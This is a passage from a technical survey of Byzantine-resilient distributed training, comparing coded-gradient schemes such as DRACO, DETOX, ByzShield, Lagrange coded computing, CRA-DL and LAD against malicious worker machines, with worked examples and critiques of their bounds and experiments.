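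The rounds of messages are the more serious overhead. At 50 milliseconds per exchange, 105 rounds take about five seconds. In DRACO's test with five attackers, the terminals spent about 21 seconds per training round computing eleven copies, and computing six would have saved nine or ten seconds of that. So the exchange could save more time than it takes even in the worst case, and it adds no extra rounds of messages if no terminal sends false results.

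That comparison leaves out the time terminals need to answer the questions. Training software normally adds up gradients without keeping the individual ones. Keeping 10,000 gradients with a million 16-bit entries each would take 20 gigabytes per terminal. Otherwise, the terminal has to recompute the gradients for half of its samples, then a quarter, then an eighth, which adds up to almost one more pass over its data per contest. An attacker who can take over different terminals in every round could force this recomputation repeatedly. If the attacker controls the same terminals throughout, the server can permanently exclude each malicious terminal it identifies, so there are at most s contests during training.

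Rounding can also cause false accusations. The server subtracts one sum from another and treats any mismatch as evidence of a false report, but in ordinary computer arithmetic, the sums of two halves rarely add up to exactly the total. Hofmeister and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that gradients take values from a finite set. Terminals could satisfy that assumption by rounding each sample's gradient to whole multiples of a small step, since sums of whole numbers don't depend on the order of addition. But their results would still have to match the server's computation exactly, which on mixed hardware requires reproducible software like RepOps.

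The server may be unable to compute even one gradient of a very large model. *Verde* narrows disputes in the same way, but across whole training runs and down to single operations. Two or more companies train the same model and send short fingerprints of their intermediate results. A referee finds the first training step at which the fingerprints differ, then the first operation within that step that differs, such as one matrix multiplication, and recomputes only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The companies have to rerun parts of the training to produce finer fingerprints, but with 20 checkpoints at each level this adds less than 6 per cent. The referee gets the correct result as long as one company is honest. Once the halving scheme has traced a dispute to a single gradient, a server could likewise find the first operation that differs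 and recompute only that.

In all these schemes, the server or referee must be able to read the disputed data. This is easy to arrange in a data centre, but federated learning is designed to prevent it.

### When no two terminals have the same task

The halving compares two terminals that have processed the same samples. In a cyclic assignment, no two terminals have the same task, so their results can't be compared directly. In *Interactive Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding for General Data Assignments*, Jain, Maßny and colleagues (2024) compare groups of terminals instead, which works because different groups can decode the same sum in gradient coding.

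Their example uses Tandon and colleagues' three-terminal code, with messages ½g₁ + g₂, g₂ − g₃ and ½g₁ + g₃. Suppose again that the gradients are 1, 2 and 3, so the sum should be 6, and that terminal 3 sends 10 instead of 3.5. The server compares two pairs that share terminal 3 and requests from every terminal the part of its message that depends on g₁ and g₂. Terminal 3 should send 0.5, but suppose it sends 7.

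| Decoded value | Terminals 1 and 3 | Terminals 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| g₁ + g₂ + g₃ | 12.5 | 19 |
| g₁ + g₂ | 9.5 | 16 |
| g₂ | 2 | 2 |
| g₁, by subtraction | 7.5 | 14 |

In the second pair, only terminal 3 processes block 1, so it must have reported g₁ as 14. The server computes g₁, gets 1, and excludes terminal 3. The other two messages give the correct sum. Any error in terminal 3's message would make the two pairs' totals differ, because the decoder counts that message once in one pair and twice in the other.

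This works for any assignment that gives every sample the same number of copies, but it is less efficient. With s + u copies, the server may have to compute s + 1 − u gradients instead of ⌊s/u⌋. With five malicious terminals and eight copies (s = 5, u = 3), that is three gradients instead of one. Whole groups must respond to each query, so the traffic grows with the number of terminals. With 45 terminals, five of them malicious, six copies and a million samples, it can reach 4,100 numbers, which is negligible compared with 45 gradients of a million entries each. However, Jain and colleagues do not analyse numerical stability. The decoding weights can magnify rounding errors, which makes it harder to distinguish a small falsification from noise.

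A cyclic assignment can also reduce the server's work. In *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations*, Rajesh, Karamchandani and Prabhakaran (2025) study a harder problem, in which the server needs the correct result of every task, not just their sum. With s liars and s + u copies of each task, the server never has to compute more than ⌊s/u⌋ tasks itself. If the assignment is cyclic and there are λ tasks for every terminal, the server also never has to compute more than ⌊(s + u + 1) / (u + 1/λ)⌋. They prove that the smaller of these two numbers is the best possible.

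For five liars and six copies, the limit is three computations with one task per terminal, four with two tasks, and five with three or more. The worst attack needs several liars who share several tasks, and too few terminals overlap in a cyclic assignment with few tasks per terminal. The result also applies to gradients, because a server that knows the gradient of every block can add them up. But the saving only appears if the blocks are large, so the server would compute three large blocks instead of five single samples. In the basic protocol, each terminal must also send a separate vector for each of its blocks.

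### Checking only some rounds

With s + 1 copies, terminals do s + 1 times the necessary work even if none of them is malicious. Gupta and Vaidya avoid most of this extra work in *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* by checking only some rounds. Each terminal first processes its own share of the data, without copies. Once the messages have arrived, the server checks them with probability q. In a check, other terminals recompute the gradients until there are s + 1 copies of each. If the copies of a gradient differ, s more terminals recompute it, and a majority vote identifies the terminals that sent false gradients. The server excludes those terminals from the rest of training. It doesn't compute any gradients itself.

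Suppose up to five terminals may send false gradients and the server checks one round in 20. A check multiplies that round's computation by six, so on average training takes 1.25 times as much computation as it would without protection. The server therefore uses 80 per cent of the gradients that terminals compute, whereas it would use 9 per cent with DRACO. Gupta and Vaidya's formula gives a higher figure, an expected efficiency of at least 95 per cent, because it averages the efficiency of individual rounds.

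A terminal that sends false results with probability p in each round remains undetected after t rounds with probability at most (1 − qp)ᵗ. If it does so in every round, its chance of remaining undetected after 100 rounds is at most 0.6 per cent. The limit is similar after 1,000 rounds if it does so in a tenth of them.

False updates enter the model until the server catches the terminal sending them. A terminal that sends one in every round gets an average of 19 through before the first check. Gupta and Vaidya argue that this does no lasting harm, because training converges from any starting point and can recover once the malicious terminals are removed. Their argument is convincing if the model has a single best setting and many rounds remain. A neural network may recover to a worse solution. An attacker can also wait until the last round and then have a 95 per cent chance of replacing the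 final model with any other, since one terminal can move an ordinary average to any value. To prevent this, the server would have to check every round near the end, for enough rounds that training could recover from any false updates accepted earlier.

The paper also proposes checking more often when the model's error is high. With five terminals that always send false updates, its formula sets the probability of a check to 89 per cent when the average error is 2 and to 11 per cent when it is 0.1. Checks are therefore most frequent in the early rounds, when there is the most time to undo a false update, and become rarer as training nears its end. This is a poor defence against an attacker who knows the schedule, because they can wait for the later rounds, when checks are rarer and there is less time to undo a false update.

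Exclusion only works if the same machines stay malicious, as Gupta and Vaidya assume. If the attacker can move to new machines each round, the server excludes machines that are no longer compromised while the newly compromised ones send malicious updates. DRACO and the halving scheme avoid this problem because they recover the correct sum separately in each round.

### Encoding the data before training

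In gradient coding, a terminal computes the gradients of its blocks one at a time and then mixes them. If it could mix the blocks first and compute only once, redundancy would require much less computation. This works whenever the computation is linear, meaning that applying it to a mixture of blocks gives the same mixture of the separate results.

For example, a server with two data vectors x₁ and x₂ and parameters w might need the products x₁·w = 3 and x₂·w = 5. It has four terminals, one of them malicious. Before training, the server gives them the vectors x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂, x₁ + 3x₂ and x₁ + 4x₂. Each terminal multiplies its vector by w, and the correct answers are 8, 13, 18 and 23. These lie on a straight line whose intercept is x₁·w and whose slope is x₂·w. If the third terminal sends 40 instead of 18, the other three answers still lie on that line, and no other line passes through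 three of the four. The server can therefore recover both products from four multiplications, whereas using three copies of each vector would take six.

This doesn't violate DRACO's lower bound, because every terminal processes a mixture of both vectors. Mixing only removes the need for a separate computation per block.

*Data Encoding for Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Optimization* (Data, Song and Diggavi, 2019) uses this idea to train generalised linear models. These models use a sample x only through the weighted sum x·w. Linear regression predicts that sum, while logistic regression turns it into a probability. If the samples are the rows of a matrix X, the gradient is Xᵀv, where Xᵀ is the transpose of X and entry i of v is the rate at which the error on sample i changes with xᵢ·w. Each terminal stores encoded pieces of both X and Xᵀ. Each training round has three steps.

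1. The server sends out w. The terminals multiply their pieces of X by it, and the server corrects the false answers and recovers Xw.
2. The server computes v from Xw and the correct labels. This is the only nonlinear step, and it takes one small calculation per sample.
3. The server sends out v. The terminals multiply their pieces of Xᵀ by it, and the server corrects the answers again and recovers the gradient.

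The server recovers the exact gradient as long as fewer than half of the terminals are malicious, whatever they send and however much the data vary. A malicious terminal can corrupt its whole message, so the server only has to identify the malicious terminals once per step. Data and colleagues reduce this to a single calculation on N numbers, which is much faster than decoding each entry separately.

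The terminals together store 2N/(N − 2s) times the original amount of data. The factor of two arises because they hold both X and Xᵀ. Data and colleagues compare this with DRACO in two cases.

| Terminals | Malicious | Encoded data | DRACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.5 | 201 |
| 150 | 50 | 6 | 101 |

The saving in computation is even larger. Even without protection, terminals have to multiply by both X and Xᵀ, so the factor of two cancels and each terminal does N/(N − 2s) times the normal work. With 150 terminals, 50 of them malicious, that is three times the normal work, compared with 101 times for DRACO.

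This also removes DRACO's worst limitation. If one terminal in ten is malicious, 50,000 terminals with encoded data do the work of 40,000 unprotected ones. Under DRACO, they would do the work of fewer than five. The advantage disappears only when almost half of the terminals are malicious. At the maximum, s = (N − 1)/2, the encoded data take up 2N times as much space as the original data, twice as much as under DRACO.

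Encoding the data takes 2s + 1 times as long as simply distributing them. For 50 malicious terminals this is again a factor of 101, but it applies only once instead of in every round. Each terminal sends (n + d)/(N − 2s) numbers per round, so traffic now depends on the number of samples n as well as the number of parameters d. With 150 terminals, 50 of them malicious, a million samples and 1,000 parameters, each terminal sends about 20,000 numbers per round, compared with 1,000 for an ordinary gradient. With as many parameters as samples, each terminal would send only a twenty-fifth as many numbers as an ordinary gradient contains.

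The method does not carry over to neural networks. It relies on a fixed matrix that the server encodes once and on a single nonlinear step that the server can do alone. A neural network alternates between multiplications and nonlinear functions, so the server would have to collect, correct and redistribute the results at every layer. After the first layer, the multiplications also no longer involve the original data. They combine parameters with intermediate results, and both change in every round, so the server cannot encode them in advance.

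### Lagrange coded computing

*Lagrange Coded Computing* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2018) extends data encoding from linear functions to polynomials. Suppose the data are the numbers 3 and 5 and the server wants their squares. The line 3 + 2z equals 3 at z = 0 and 5 at z = 1. The server gives five terminals one value each from this line, at z = 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. These values are 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15. The terminals square them and return 49, 81, 121, 169 and 225.

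The squares lie on the parabola (3 + 2z)² instead of a line. If one terminal returns a false answer, only one parabola passes through four of the five answers. The server finds that parabola and evaluates it at z = 0 and z = 1 to get 9 and 25, the squares of 3 and 5, although no terminal squared either number.

In general, the server draws a polynomial of degree M − 1 through M data blocks. If terminals apply a polynomial function of degree D, their answers lie on a polynomial of degree (M − 1)D. Identifying that polynomial despite s false answers requires

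(M − 1)D + 2s + 1 ≤ N

Each additional malicious terminal therefore requires two more terminals, while repetition would require two more copies of the whole dataset. In linear regression the gradient has degree 2, because it multiplies each sample by an error that depends on the sample. For 150 terminals, 50 of them malicious, the condition allows 25 blocks. Each terminal stores one block, so together they store six times the original data, the same as in Data and colleagues' method.

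The degree greatly affects the load. The table gives the largest possible number of blocks for 150 terminals and 50 liars, and the resulting load relative to a system without protection.

| Degree of the function | Blocks | Load |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 3 |
| 2 | 25 | 6 |
| 4 | 13 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 30 |
| 49 | 2 | 75 |
| 50 or more | 1 | 150 |

With only one block, every terminal processes all the data, so the encoding has no benefit. Composing layers multiplies their degrees, so a network with ten layers that each square their input would have degree 1,024. Most neural networks use functions that are not polynomials. A designer could approximate them with polynomials, but a close approximation usually needs a high degree.

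Yu and colleagues describe their scheme as optimal, but for malicious terminals they prove this only among schemes with linear encoding, and only for multilinear functions, which are linear in each input separately. The server can also hide the data from the terminals by adding T random blocks before encoding, so that no group of T terminals can learn anything about the data from what it receives. Each random block requires D more terminals. The server still sees all the data, whereas federated learning keeps the raw data on the terminals and away from the server.

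### Real numbers and other functions

The original scheme works with whole numbers modulo a large prime. This avoids rounding errors and makes the privacy guarantee exact, but results that exceed the prime wrap around to smaller, incorrect values, which is more likely with large datasets. Analog Lagrange coded computing, a later variant, uses ordinary floating-point numbers and places the terminals' points on a circle in the complex plane. It tolerates slow terminals and keeps the data private, but it had no protection against false answers.

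Borah and Harshan (2025), in *Robust Analog Lagrange Coded Computing*, add that protection. They show that the honest answers form a Fourier code, which has the same kind of structure as DRACO's cyclic code, so the server can locate and remove false answers with known algorithms. As with DRACO's code, rounding noise may lead the server to identify an honest terminal as dishonest. Borah and Harshan reduce this risk by using the whole matrix of results that each terminal returns. Every entry gives separate evidence about the same set of dishonest terminals, so combining the entries makes the identification more reliable. The improvement is largest when there are as many dishonest terminals as the code can handle.

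Attackers can also exploit rounding noise. Borah and Harshan prove that colluding terminals do the most damage if some of them return correct results. The attackers aim to make the server misidentify which terminals sent false results, and a well-chosen smaller set is easier to confuse with rounding noise. So in floating-point arithmetic, unlike in exact arithmetic, keeping the number of malicious terminals below the permitted limit does not guarantee the right answer.

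Other methods aren't restricted to polynomials, but their results are approximate. *Robust Berrut-Approximated Coded Computing via Discrete Cosine Transforms* (2026) combines ratios of polynomials, which can approximate many more functions, with an error-correcting code. In *Learning-Theoretic Foundation for General Coded Computing*, Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali (2026) have the server fit a smooth curve to all the answers without trying to identify the false ones. A penalty on sharp bends limits how far a few false answers can shift the curve. This requires the function to be smooth and every answer to lie within a known range.

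Moradi and colleagues' bound on the average squared error is proportional to (s/N)^(6/5). With a fixed number of liars, ten times as many terminals make the bound about 16 times smaller. If the liars remain a fixed share of the terminals, adding terminals doesn't reduce the bound. They tested the method on simple functions and on the outputs of trained neural networks, but did not use it to compute training gradients.

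## Combining coded gradients with robust aggregation

DRACO and the halving scheme recover the gradient sum exactly, but they need at least s + 1 copies of each block, so the load on every terminal grows with the number of attackers. Fewer copies are enough if a small error in each round is acceptable. The terminals still process overlapping data, but the server applies a robust aggregation rule instead of trying to remove every false message. The overlap makes that rule more accurate, either because a vote removes some of the false messages first or because the honest messages lie closer together.

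### Voting first, then a robust rule

An early combination is *DETOX* (2019), by Rajput, Wang and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on DRACO. It has three steps.

1. The server divides the terminals at random into groups of r, where r is odd. All terminals in a group compute the average gradient of the same samples.
2. The server takes a majority vote in each group and keeps the winning message.
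3. It sorts the N/r winners into a few larger sets, averages each set and applies a robust rule to the averages. (For some rules it does this in the opposite order.)

DETOX uses smaller groups than DRACO, so malicious terminals may win some votes, which the robust rule then has to handle. In the paper's main test, five of 45 terminals are malicious and each group has three members, whereas DRACO would need eleven per group. An attacker must control at least two terminals in a group to win its vote. With random groups, this happens in 0.43 of the 15 groups on average, and there is a 60 per cent chance that it happens in none. The malicious share therefore falls from 11 per cent of the terminals to about 3 per cent of the votes on average.

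The honest messages also improve. Each one now averages three times as many samples, so its random variation (the variance) falls to a third.

The 2019 experiments trained image classifiers under an attack called "a little is enough". The attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of each parameter's gradient, then all send the same value, shifted slightly from the mean to hide it within the spread of honest gradients. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10, an image set with ten classes.

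| Robust rule | Alone | After voting |
|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | 45% | 80% |
| Bulyan | 43% | 77% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 44% | 86% |

Voting tripled the gradient computation but often shortened training, because the robust rules had fewer messages to process. MultiKrum compares every pair of messages, so 45 terminals require 990 comparisons. DETOX ran it separately on one set of seven votes and another of eight, which required 49 in total. Under a simple reversed-gradient attack, median aggregation reached 90 per cent accuracy about five times as fast with voting as without.

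For much larger systems, the theoretical guarantees are far stronger than threefold redundancy can provide. Rajput and colleagues prove that if the redundancy r is at least 3 + 2 log₂ s, the number of corrupted votes stays roughly constant however many attackers there are. Suppose 1,000 of 80,000 terminals are malicious. DRACO would need 2,001 copies of each block, while this theorem requires 23. With 23 copies, there is a 99 per cent probability that the attackers win at most 14 of about 3,480 votes.

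The proofs in *DETOX* cover only a small share of malicious terminals, at most one in 80 for this result, but the experiments had one in nine. The final error bound also requires the server to sort the votes into more than 88 sets, and the experiments had only 15 votes. The accuracy figures are therefore evidence about one attack on one system, and the theorems don't show that they would hold under other attacks.

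### Attackers who know the groups

The bigger gap in the guarantee is its assumption that the attacker's terminals fall into groups at random. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) considers an attacker who sees the groups before choosing which terminals to take over. In each group it targets, such an attacker takes over only the (r + 1)/2 terminals needed to win the vote. In the test with 45 terminals, an attacker with five could win two of the 15 votes. Voting would have helped this attacker slightly, since it would control 13 per cent of the votes with 11 per cent of the terminals.

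Attackers who place themselves perfectly can win a share of the votes at most 2r/(r + 1) times their share of the terminals, a factor that is always less than two. In the system with 80,000 terminals, they would win 83 votes instead of 14, or 2.4 per cent of the total, which a robust rule can handle. Attackers who start with more than about a quarter of the terminals are more dangerous, because nearly doubling their share could give them a majority of the votes.

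ByzShield reduces the damage by assigning copies so that any two terminals share at most one block. A group of attackers that holds a majority of the copies of one block therefore holds a majority for few other blocks. The next table gives the largest share of gradients that attackers can corrupt with 25 terminals and five copies of each block.

| Attackers | No copies | Voting in fixed groups | ByzShield |
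|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 20% | 4% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| 9 | 36% | 60% | 36% |

With nine attackers, training with fixed groups stayed at 10 per cent accuracy, equivalent to guessing among ten classes, while ByzShield still converged. However, ByzShield needs a separate vote on each block, so every terminal uploads five gradients instead of one. Konstantinidis and colleagues repeated the objection to DETOX's assumption of random attackers in their 2022 paper.

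If the attacker can't move between machines, the server can defend against it with less overhead by replacing the fixed groups with new random ones each round. Attackers who learn the groups after the draw can't rearrange themselves, and an unlucky draw affects one round instead of all of training.

### How averaging shrinks the spread

Two later methods drop the vote. Each terminal sends the average gradient of several blocks, and the server applies a robust aggregation rule to all N messages. Averaging brings the honest messages closer together but doesn't reduce the number of false ones.

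Li, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training*, calculate by how much. Suppose there are N blocks whose gradients have an average squared distance of at most β² from their mean. A terminal picks r blocks at random and averages their gradients. The expected squared distance of its message from the mean is then at most

β² (N − r) / (r (N − 1))

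Pollsters use the same formula for sampling error. If a terminal could pick the same block twice, the spread would be β²/r. Requiring r different blocks multiplies this by (N − r)/(N − 1), which is zero when the terminal processes all N blocks. The formula gives the spread of 1 found in the earlier four-block example, where N = 4, r = 3 and β² = 9.

For 100 blocks the formula gives the following values.

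| Blocks per terminal | Squared spread | Typical distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | β² | β |
| 10 | 0.091β² | 0.30β |
| 20 | 0.040β² | 0.20β |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The first few copies help most. Going from one block to ten removes 91 per cent of the squared spread, and the next ten remove only another five per cent of the original. The bound on a robust rule's squared error shrinks in the same proportion.

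Averaging should also weaken the "a little is enough" attack, which hides a false value within the spread of the honest messages. If averaging shrinks that spread to a third of its former size, the false value must fall within the smaller spread to stay hidden.

### Coded robust aggregation

Li, Xiao and Skoglund (2025), in *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, call their method CRA-DL. The server cuts the data into M blocks and gives each terminal r of them before training starts. The assignment aims for an overlap of r²/M blocks between any two terminals, which is what random assignment would produce on average. In each round, terminal j computes the gradients of its blocks and sends

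gⱼ = sum of ∇fₖ / nₖ over the blocks k that it holds

where ∇fₖ is the gradient of block k and nₖ is the number of terminals that hold the block. Dividing by nₖ means that the messages of N honest terminals add up to the full gradient, with each block counted once. The server then applies its robust rule and updates the model.

The analysis measures robustness in a slightly different way from the coefficient κ. It uses a definition from *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023), in which a rule's squared error is at most C² times the squared distance of the farthest honest message from the honest mean. The constant C depends on the rule and on the share of attackers. If the blocks have about the same number of copies, the theorem says that after many rounds the squared gradient, averaged over the blocks, is at most

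β² · √2 C (1 − r/M) / (1 − 2√2 C (1 − r/M))

Here β² limits the squared distance of every block from the mean, not just the average. The bound falls to zero when every terminal holds all the data. But it applies only if the denominator is positive, which requires

C < 1 / (2√2 (1 − r/M))

This condition is demanding. With 100 terminals, 20 of them malicious, the paper's formula for the trimmed mean, C² = 2α(1 − α)/(1 − 2α)² with α = 0.2, gives C = 0.94. Then 1 − r/M must be below 0.375, so each terminal must process more than 62.5 per cent of the data. DRACO recovers the exact gradient in the same system with each terminal processing 41 per cent. Other aggregation rules require each terminal to process even more data than the trimmed mean does, as the next table shows for this system.

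| Rule | C | Share of the data each terminal must process |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.94 | 62.5% |
| Geometric median | 2.67 | 87% |
| Krum | 3.05 | 88% |
| Coordinate-wise median, 100 parameters | 8.84 | 96% |
| DRACO (exact recovery) | – | 41% |

Wherever the theorem applies with 20 per cent attackers, then, DRACO needs less computation than CRA-DL and leaves no error, so the theorem does not justify using CRA-DL there.

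### Removing the condition

The condition on C comes more from the proof than from the method. To bound the distance between two honest messages, Li, Xiao and Skoglund divide their difference into the blocks that only the first terminal holds and the blocks that only the second holds, then bound each part separately. Each part contains several copies of the average gradient, so the bound includes a term that grows with the gradient. The condition is needed only to limit that term.

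If every block has the same number of copies, the term disappears. Both terminals hold r blocks, so each has the same number of blocks that the other lacks, and the copies of the average gradient cancel in the subtraction. With M = N, the squared distance between two messages is then at most about 4(1 − r/M)²β². The rest of the proof works for any C. With small steps, the remaining squared gradient is at most about 4C²(1 − r/M)²β².

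This version covers small r, but the guaranteed improvement is modest. A terminal with 10 per cent of the data has a factor of 0.9² = 0.81, so copying every block ten times lowers the bound by only 19 per cent. The spread formula predicts a reduction of 91 per cent for the same amount of work. The figures differ because the CRA-DL analysis covers the worst case, in which all the blocks that one terminal holds and another lacks shift the gradient in the same direction. In a random assignment, most of those shifts cancel out.

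The proof also benefits from the assumption that a random set of terminals turns malicious in each round. Every block then loses some of its honest copies equally often, so the honest messages have the right average in the long run. If the same 20 terminals lie throughout, the blocks they hold count for too little in every round, and the bias never averages out. Li, Xiao and Skoglund describe random changes as the strongest form of attack, because the server can't identify liars by watching them over time. But an attacker who can choose which terminals to corrupt would concentrate on those that share a few important blocks.

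### CRA-DL's experiments

The experiments use far less redundancy than the theorem requires. The first experiment is a linear regression with 100 parameters and 1,000 artificial samples, with each sample as its own block. Each of the 100 terminals processes 40 blocks, or 4 per cent of the data. The attackers reverse the sign of their gradients.

With 20 attackers, CRA-DL reached a lower training loss than the same robust aggregation rules without copied samples, and lower than coded gradients with an ordinary average. It also beat a server that knew which terminals were malicious and ignored them. That server lost the samples held by the attackers, whereas honest terminals in CRA-DL usually had copies of those samples.

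With ten attackers, CRA-DL did almost as well as training without any attack. Li, Xiao and Skoglund point out that the halving scheme would need 110 blocks per terminal to cover ten attackers, compared with 40 for CRA-DL. But the test favoured CRA-DL because all the samples followed the same underlying relationship. One setting of the parameters then fits nearly all of them, and close to that setting every gradient is small, so even uncoded messages are similar. When they gave the samples different underlying relationships, training stopped at a higher loss, and adding copies lowered it. That result is more relevant because the method is meant for varied data.

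The terminals received their blocks at random, to approximate the planned overlap. Each terminal held 40 blocks, so a block had four copies on average, but the number varied widely. If each terminal drew its blocks independently, about 17 of the 1,000 blocks would have gone to no terminal. Real deployments would do better to fix the number of copies of each block and randomise only which terminals hold them.

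The second experiment trains a small neural network to recognise MNIST handwritten digits. The 60,000 images form 100 blocks, each of 100 terminals processes ten blocks, and 20 terminals are malicious. The server aggregates with the coordinate-wise median. For this rule and network size, the theorem would require each terminal to process 98 of the 100 blocks.

When the researchers shuffled the images, the median alone did better than averaging, and CRA-DL did best. When they sorted the images so that each block contained only one digit, the median alone did worse than averaging, while CRA-DL remained the best of the four methods. A terminal with a single block of sevens sends a gradient that terminals with other digits would not send, and the median discards most of what makes it different. A terminal with ten random blocks usually has six or seven different digits, so its gradient is much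 more similar to those of other terminals.

An ordinary average, which offers no protection, beat a robust rule, which suggests that the test was a poor one. Reversing the sign of a gradient is a weak attack. Rajput and colleagues had already found in 2019 that all the robust rules they tried coped well with reversed gradients, with or without voting. The CRA-DL experiments show that averaging blocks helps with varied data, but not how well it resists attackers who adapt to the rule.

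### Cyclic tasks and a new draw in each round

LAD, the 2026 method from Li, Allouah and colleagues, keeps the averaging but randomizes the assignment in every round. The server first splits the dataset into N blocks and copies all of them to every terminal. It also lists N tasks in a cyclic pattern. The first covers positions 1 to r, the second positions 2 to r + 1, and so on, returning to position 1 after position N. Each round then has four steps.

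1. The server draws a random order of the blocks, which determines the block at each position, and randomly gives each terminal one task.
2. It sends the draw and the current parameters to the terminals.
3. Each terminal computes the gradients of the r blocks in its task and sends their average, gⱼ = (sum of the r gradients) / r.
4. The server applies a robust rule with coefficient κ and updates the model.

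(The same paper has a variant in which terminals also compress their messages.)

Because the draw is new each round, a terminal that always sends false gradients affects different blocks each time, so no part of the data is consistently missing from the honest average. This protection fails if an attacker can see the draw before choosing which terminals to take over. Each block appears in exactly r tasks, so with r = 10, an attacker who takes over 20 terminals could control every copy of two blocks of their choice.

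Li, Allouah and colleagues prove that the cyclic pattern makes the honest average as accurate as possible for a given r, but their proof uses only the fact that every block appears in the same number of tasks. Groups of r terminals with identical tasks would therefore do equally well if r divides N. The server could then hold a vote in each group before applying the robust rule, as in DETOX, without extra gradient computation.

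### Does three copies suffice?

The LAD theorem bounds the average squared gradient over the course of training. Like CRA-DL's, it comes with a condition. In terms of the number of attackers s, it is

4κ · s (N − r) / (r (N − s)(N − 1)) < 1

Li, Allouah and colleagues give an example with 100 terminals, 35 of them malicious, and a rule with κ = 1.5. They state that LAD has a smaller error than a robust rule alone when r ≥ 3. But the left side of the condition is 1.055 for r = 3, so the theorem first applies at r = 4, where the left side is 0.783.

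Meeting the condition isn't enough to show a benefit either. The claim about r = 3 rests on a comparison of two formulas that omit constant factors. With the constants kept and very small step sizes, the theorem limits the squared gradient to about 11β² for r = 4 and 5.3β² for r = 5. Allouah and colleagues guarantee 4κβ², which is 6β² here, without copying any data. LAD's published bound is therefore lower only from r = 5.

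The value of κ in the example is also optimistic. With 35 attackers among 100 terminals, no rule can have a coefficient below 1.17, so 1.5 is close to perfect. Allouah and colleagues prove a coefficient of

κ = 6a(1 + a), with a = s/(N − 2s)

for the trimmed mean, which comes to 15.2. With that value, the LAD condition requires r ≥ 25.

As with CRA-DL, a more direct argument avoids the condition. It has three steps.

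1. The honest messages are, on average, at least as close to their own mean as to the true average gradient. Their spread is therefore at most β²(N − r)/(r(N − 1)), the value from the spread formula.
2. By the definition of κ, the rule's squared error is at most κ times that spread.
3. Because the server draws the tasks at random, the honest mean equals the true average gradient in expectation. With small steps, training therefore keeps making progress until the squared average gradient is about as small as the rule's squared error.

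The lasting error is then at most about

κβ² (N − r) / (r (N − 1))

This holds for every r and every κ. The published proof gives a looser bound because it uses the full size of the gradients to bound the error of the honest mean, when only their differences from the average matter. In the example, the simpler bound is 1.5β² for r = 1 and 0.49β² for r = 3, so three copies help, as the paper states, although its theorem doesn't prove it.

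### LAD's test against DRACO

Li, Allouah and colleagues tested LAD on an artificial linear regression with 100 terminals, 100 samples and 100 parameters. Each sample was one block. Twenty terminals were malicious and multiplied their messages by −2. The server used the trimmed mean, either alone or after the neighbour-averaging step from *Fixing by Mixing*.

The training loss fell faster as r increased. With r = 20, LAD nearly matched DRACO with about half the computation, since DRACO needs 41 gradients per terminal to cover 20 attackers. Averaging neighbours at the server improved LAD further, which suggests that the two ways of bringing messages together complement each other. In a second comparison, with r = 10, LAD's advantage over the same rules without copies was larger when the samples followed different underlying relationships.

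There are three reasons to treat this as an easy test.

The attack was mild. If 80 terminals send the true gradient on average and 20 send it multiplied by −2, the mean is still 0.4 times the true gradient, so an undefended server would move in the right direction on average, at 40% of the normal speed.

The model also had 100 parameters for 100 samples, so some setting of the parameters would normally fit every sample exactly. All the gradients are zero at that setting, so the honest messages would agree there even without coding. The test therefore shows how quickly each method reduces the loss, but it can't measure the lasting error that coding is supposed to reduce.

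The researchers set the trimmed mean's parameter to 0.1. If that is the share removed at each end, the rule dropped the ten largest and ten smallest values of each model parameter. If all 20 attackers had sent the same enormous number, ten of those numbers would have remained in the average and ruined the model. To be safe against 20 attackers, a server has to trim 20 values at each end, which leaves only 60 to average. The results don't show how much this would reduce accuracy.

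### When approximate recovery is worthwhile

The simpler bound allows a comparison of LAD with the exact methods. The table is for 100 terminals, 20 attackers and a trimmed mean that removes 20 values at each end. With these settings, κ is 2.67.

| Method | Blocks per terminal | Bound on the lasting error |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean alone | 1 | 2.67β² |
| LAD | 4 | 0.65β² |
| LAD | 10 | 0.24β² |
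| LAD | 20 | 0.11β² |
| Halving scheme | 21 | 0 |
| DRACO | 41 | 0 |

LAD's comparison with DRACO leaves out LAD's closest competitor, the halving scheme, which recovers the gradient exactly with 21 copies instead of 20. LAD is therefore most useful with about three to ten blocks per terminal, too few for exact recovery in every round. It also suits systems in which the server can't compute gradients itself or wait through the halving scheme's extra rounds of messages. Even in these cases, Gupta and Vaidya's random checks are an alternative. If the server checked one round in 20, terminals would process two blocks on average, although some false updates would get through.

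The best number of copies also depends on the data. If the blocks are random samples from one large collection, β² is small and a robust rule may be accurate enough without copies. If each block comes from a different region or kind of user, β² is large, and ten copies remove most of the resulting error.

LAD needs extra storage as well as extra computation, because every terminal stores the whole dataset even if it processes only three blocks per round. A system with 100 terminals therefore holds 100 copies. CRA-DL needs less storage because each terminal keeps only its own r blocks, but those blocks are not redrawn each round.

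All three methods also require a server that is allowed to distribute the data. Rajput and colleagues identify this as the obstacle to using DETOX in federated learning, and Li, Allouah and colleagues likewise distinguish LAD's setting from federated learning. Li, Xiao and Skoglund nevertheless recommend CRA-DL for health care and finance. With the redundancy used in their digit experiment, each hospital in such a system would receive a tenth of all the patients' records.

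## Communication cost and compressed messages

Redundant schemes multiply the terminals' computation, but they barely change how much each terminal uploads per round. Most of their extra traffic comes before training, when the server copies data to the terminals. A fair comparison therefore measures four kinds of traffic separately: copying the data, uploading messages, responding to extra requests from the server, and downloading the updated model.

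### Four costs on one example

Suppose 100 terminals, ten of them malicious, train a model with a million parameters. At 32 bits per number, a gradient or a copy of the model takes 4 megabytes (MB). The training data are a million samples of 10 kilobytes each, or 10 gigabytes (GB) in total, split into 100 blocks of 0.1 GB. CRA-DL and LAD let the designer choose the redundancy, which here is ten blocks per terminal per round.

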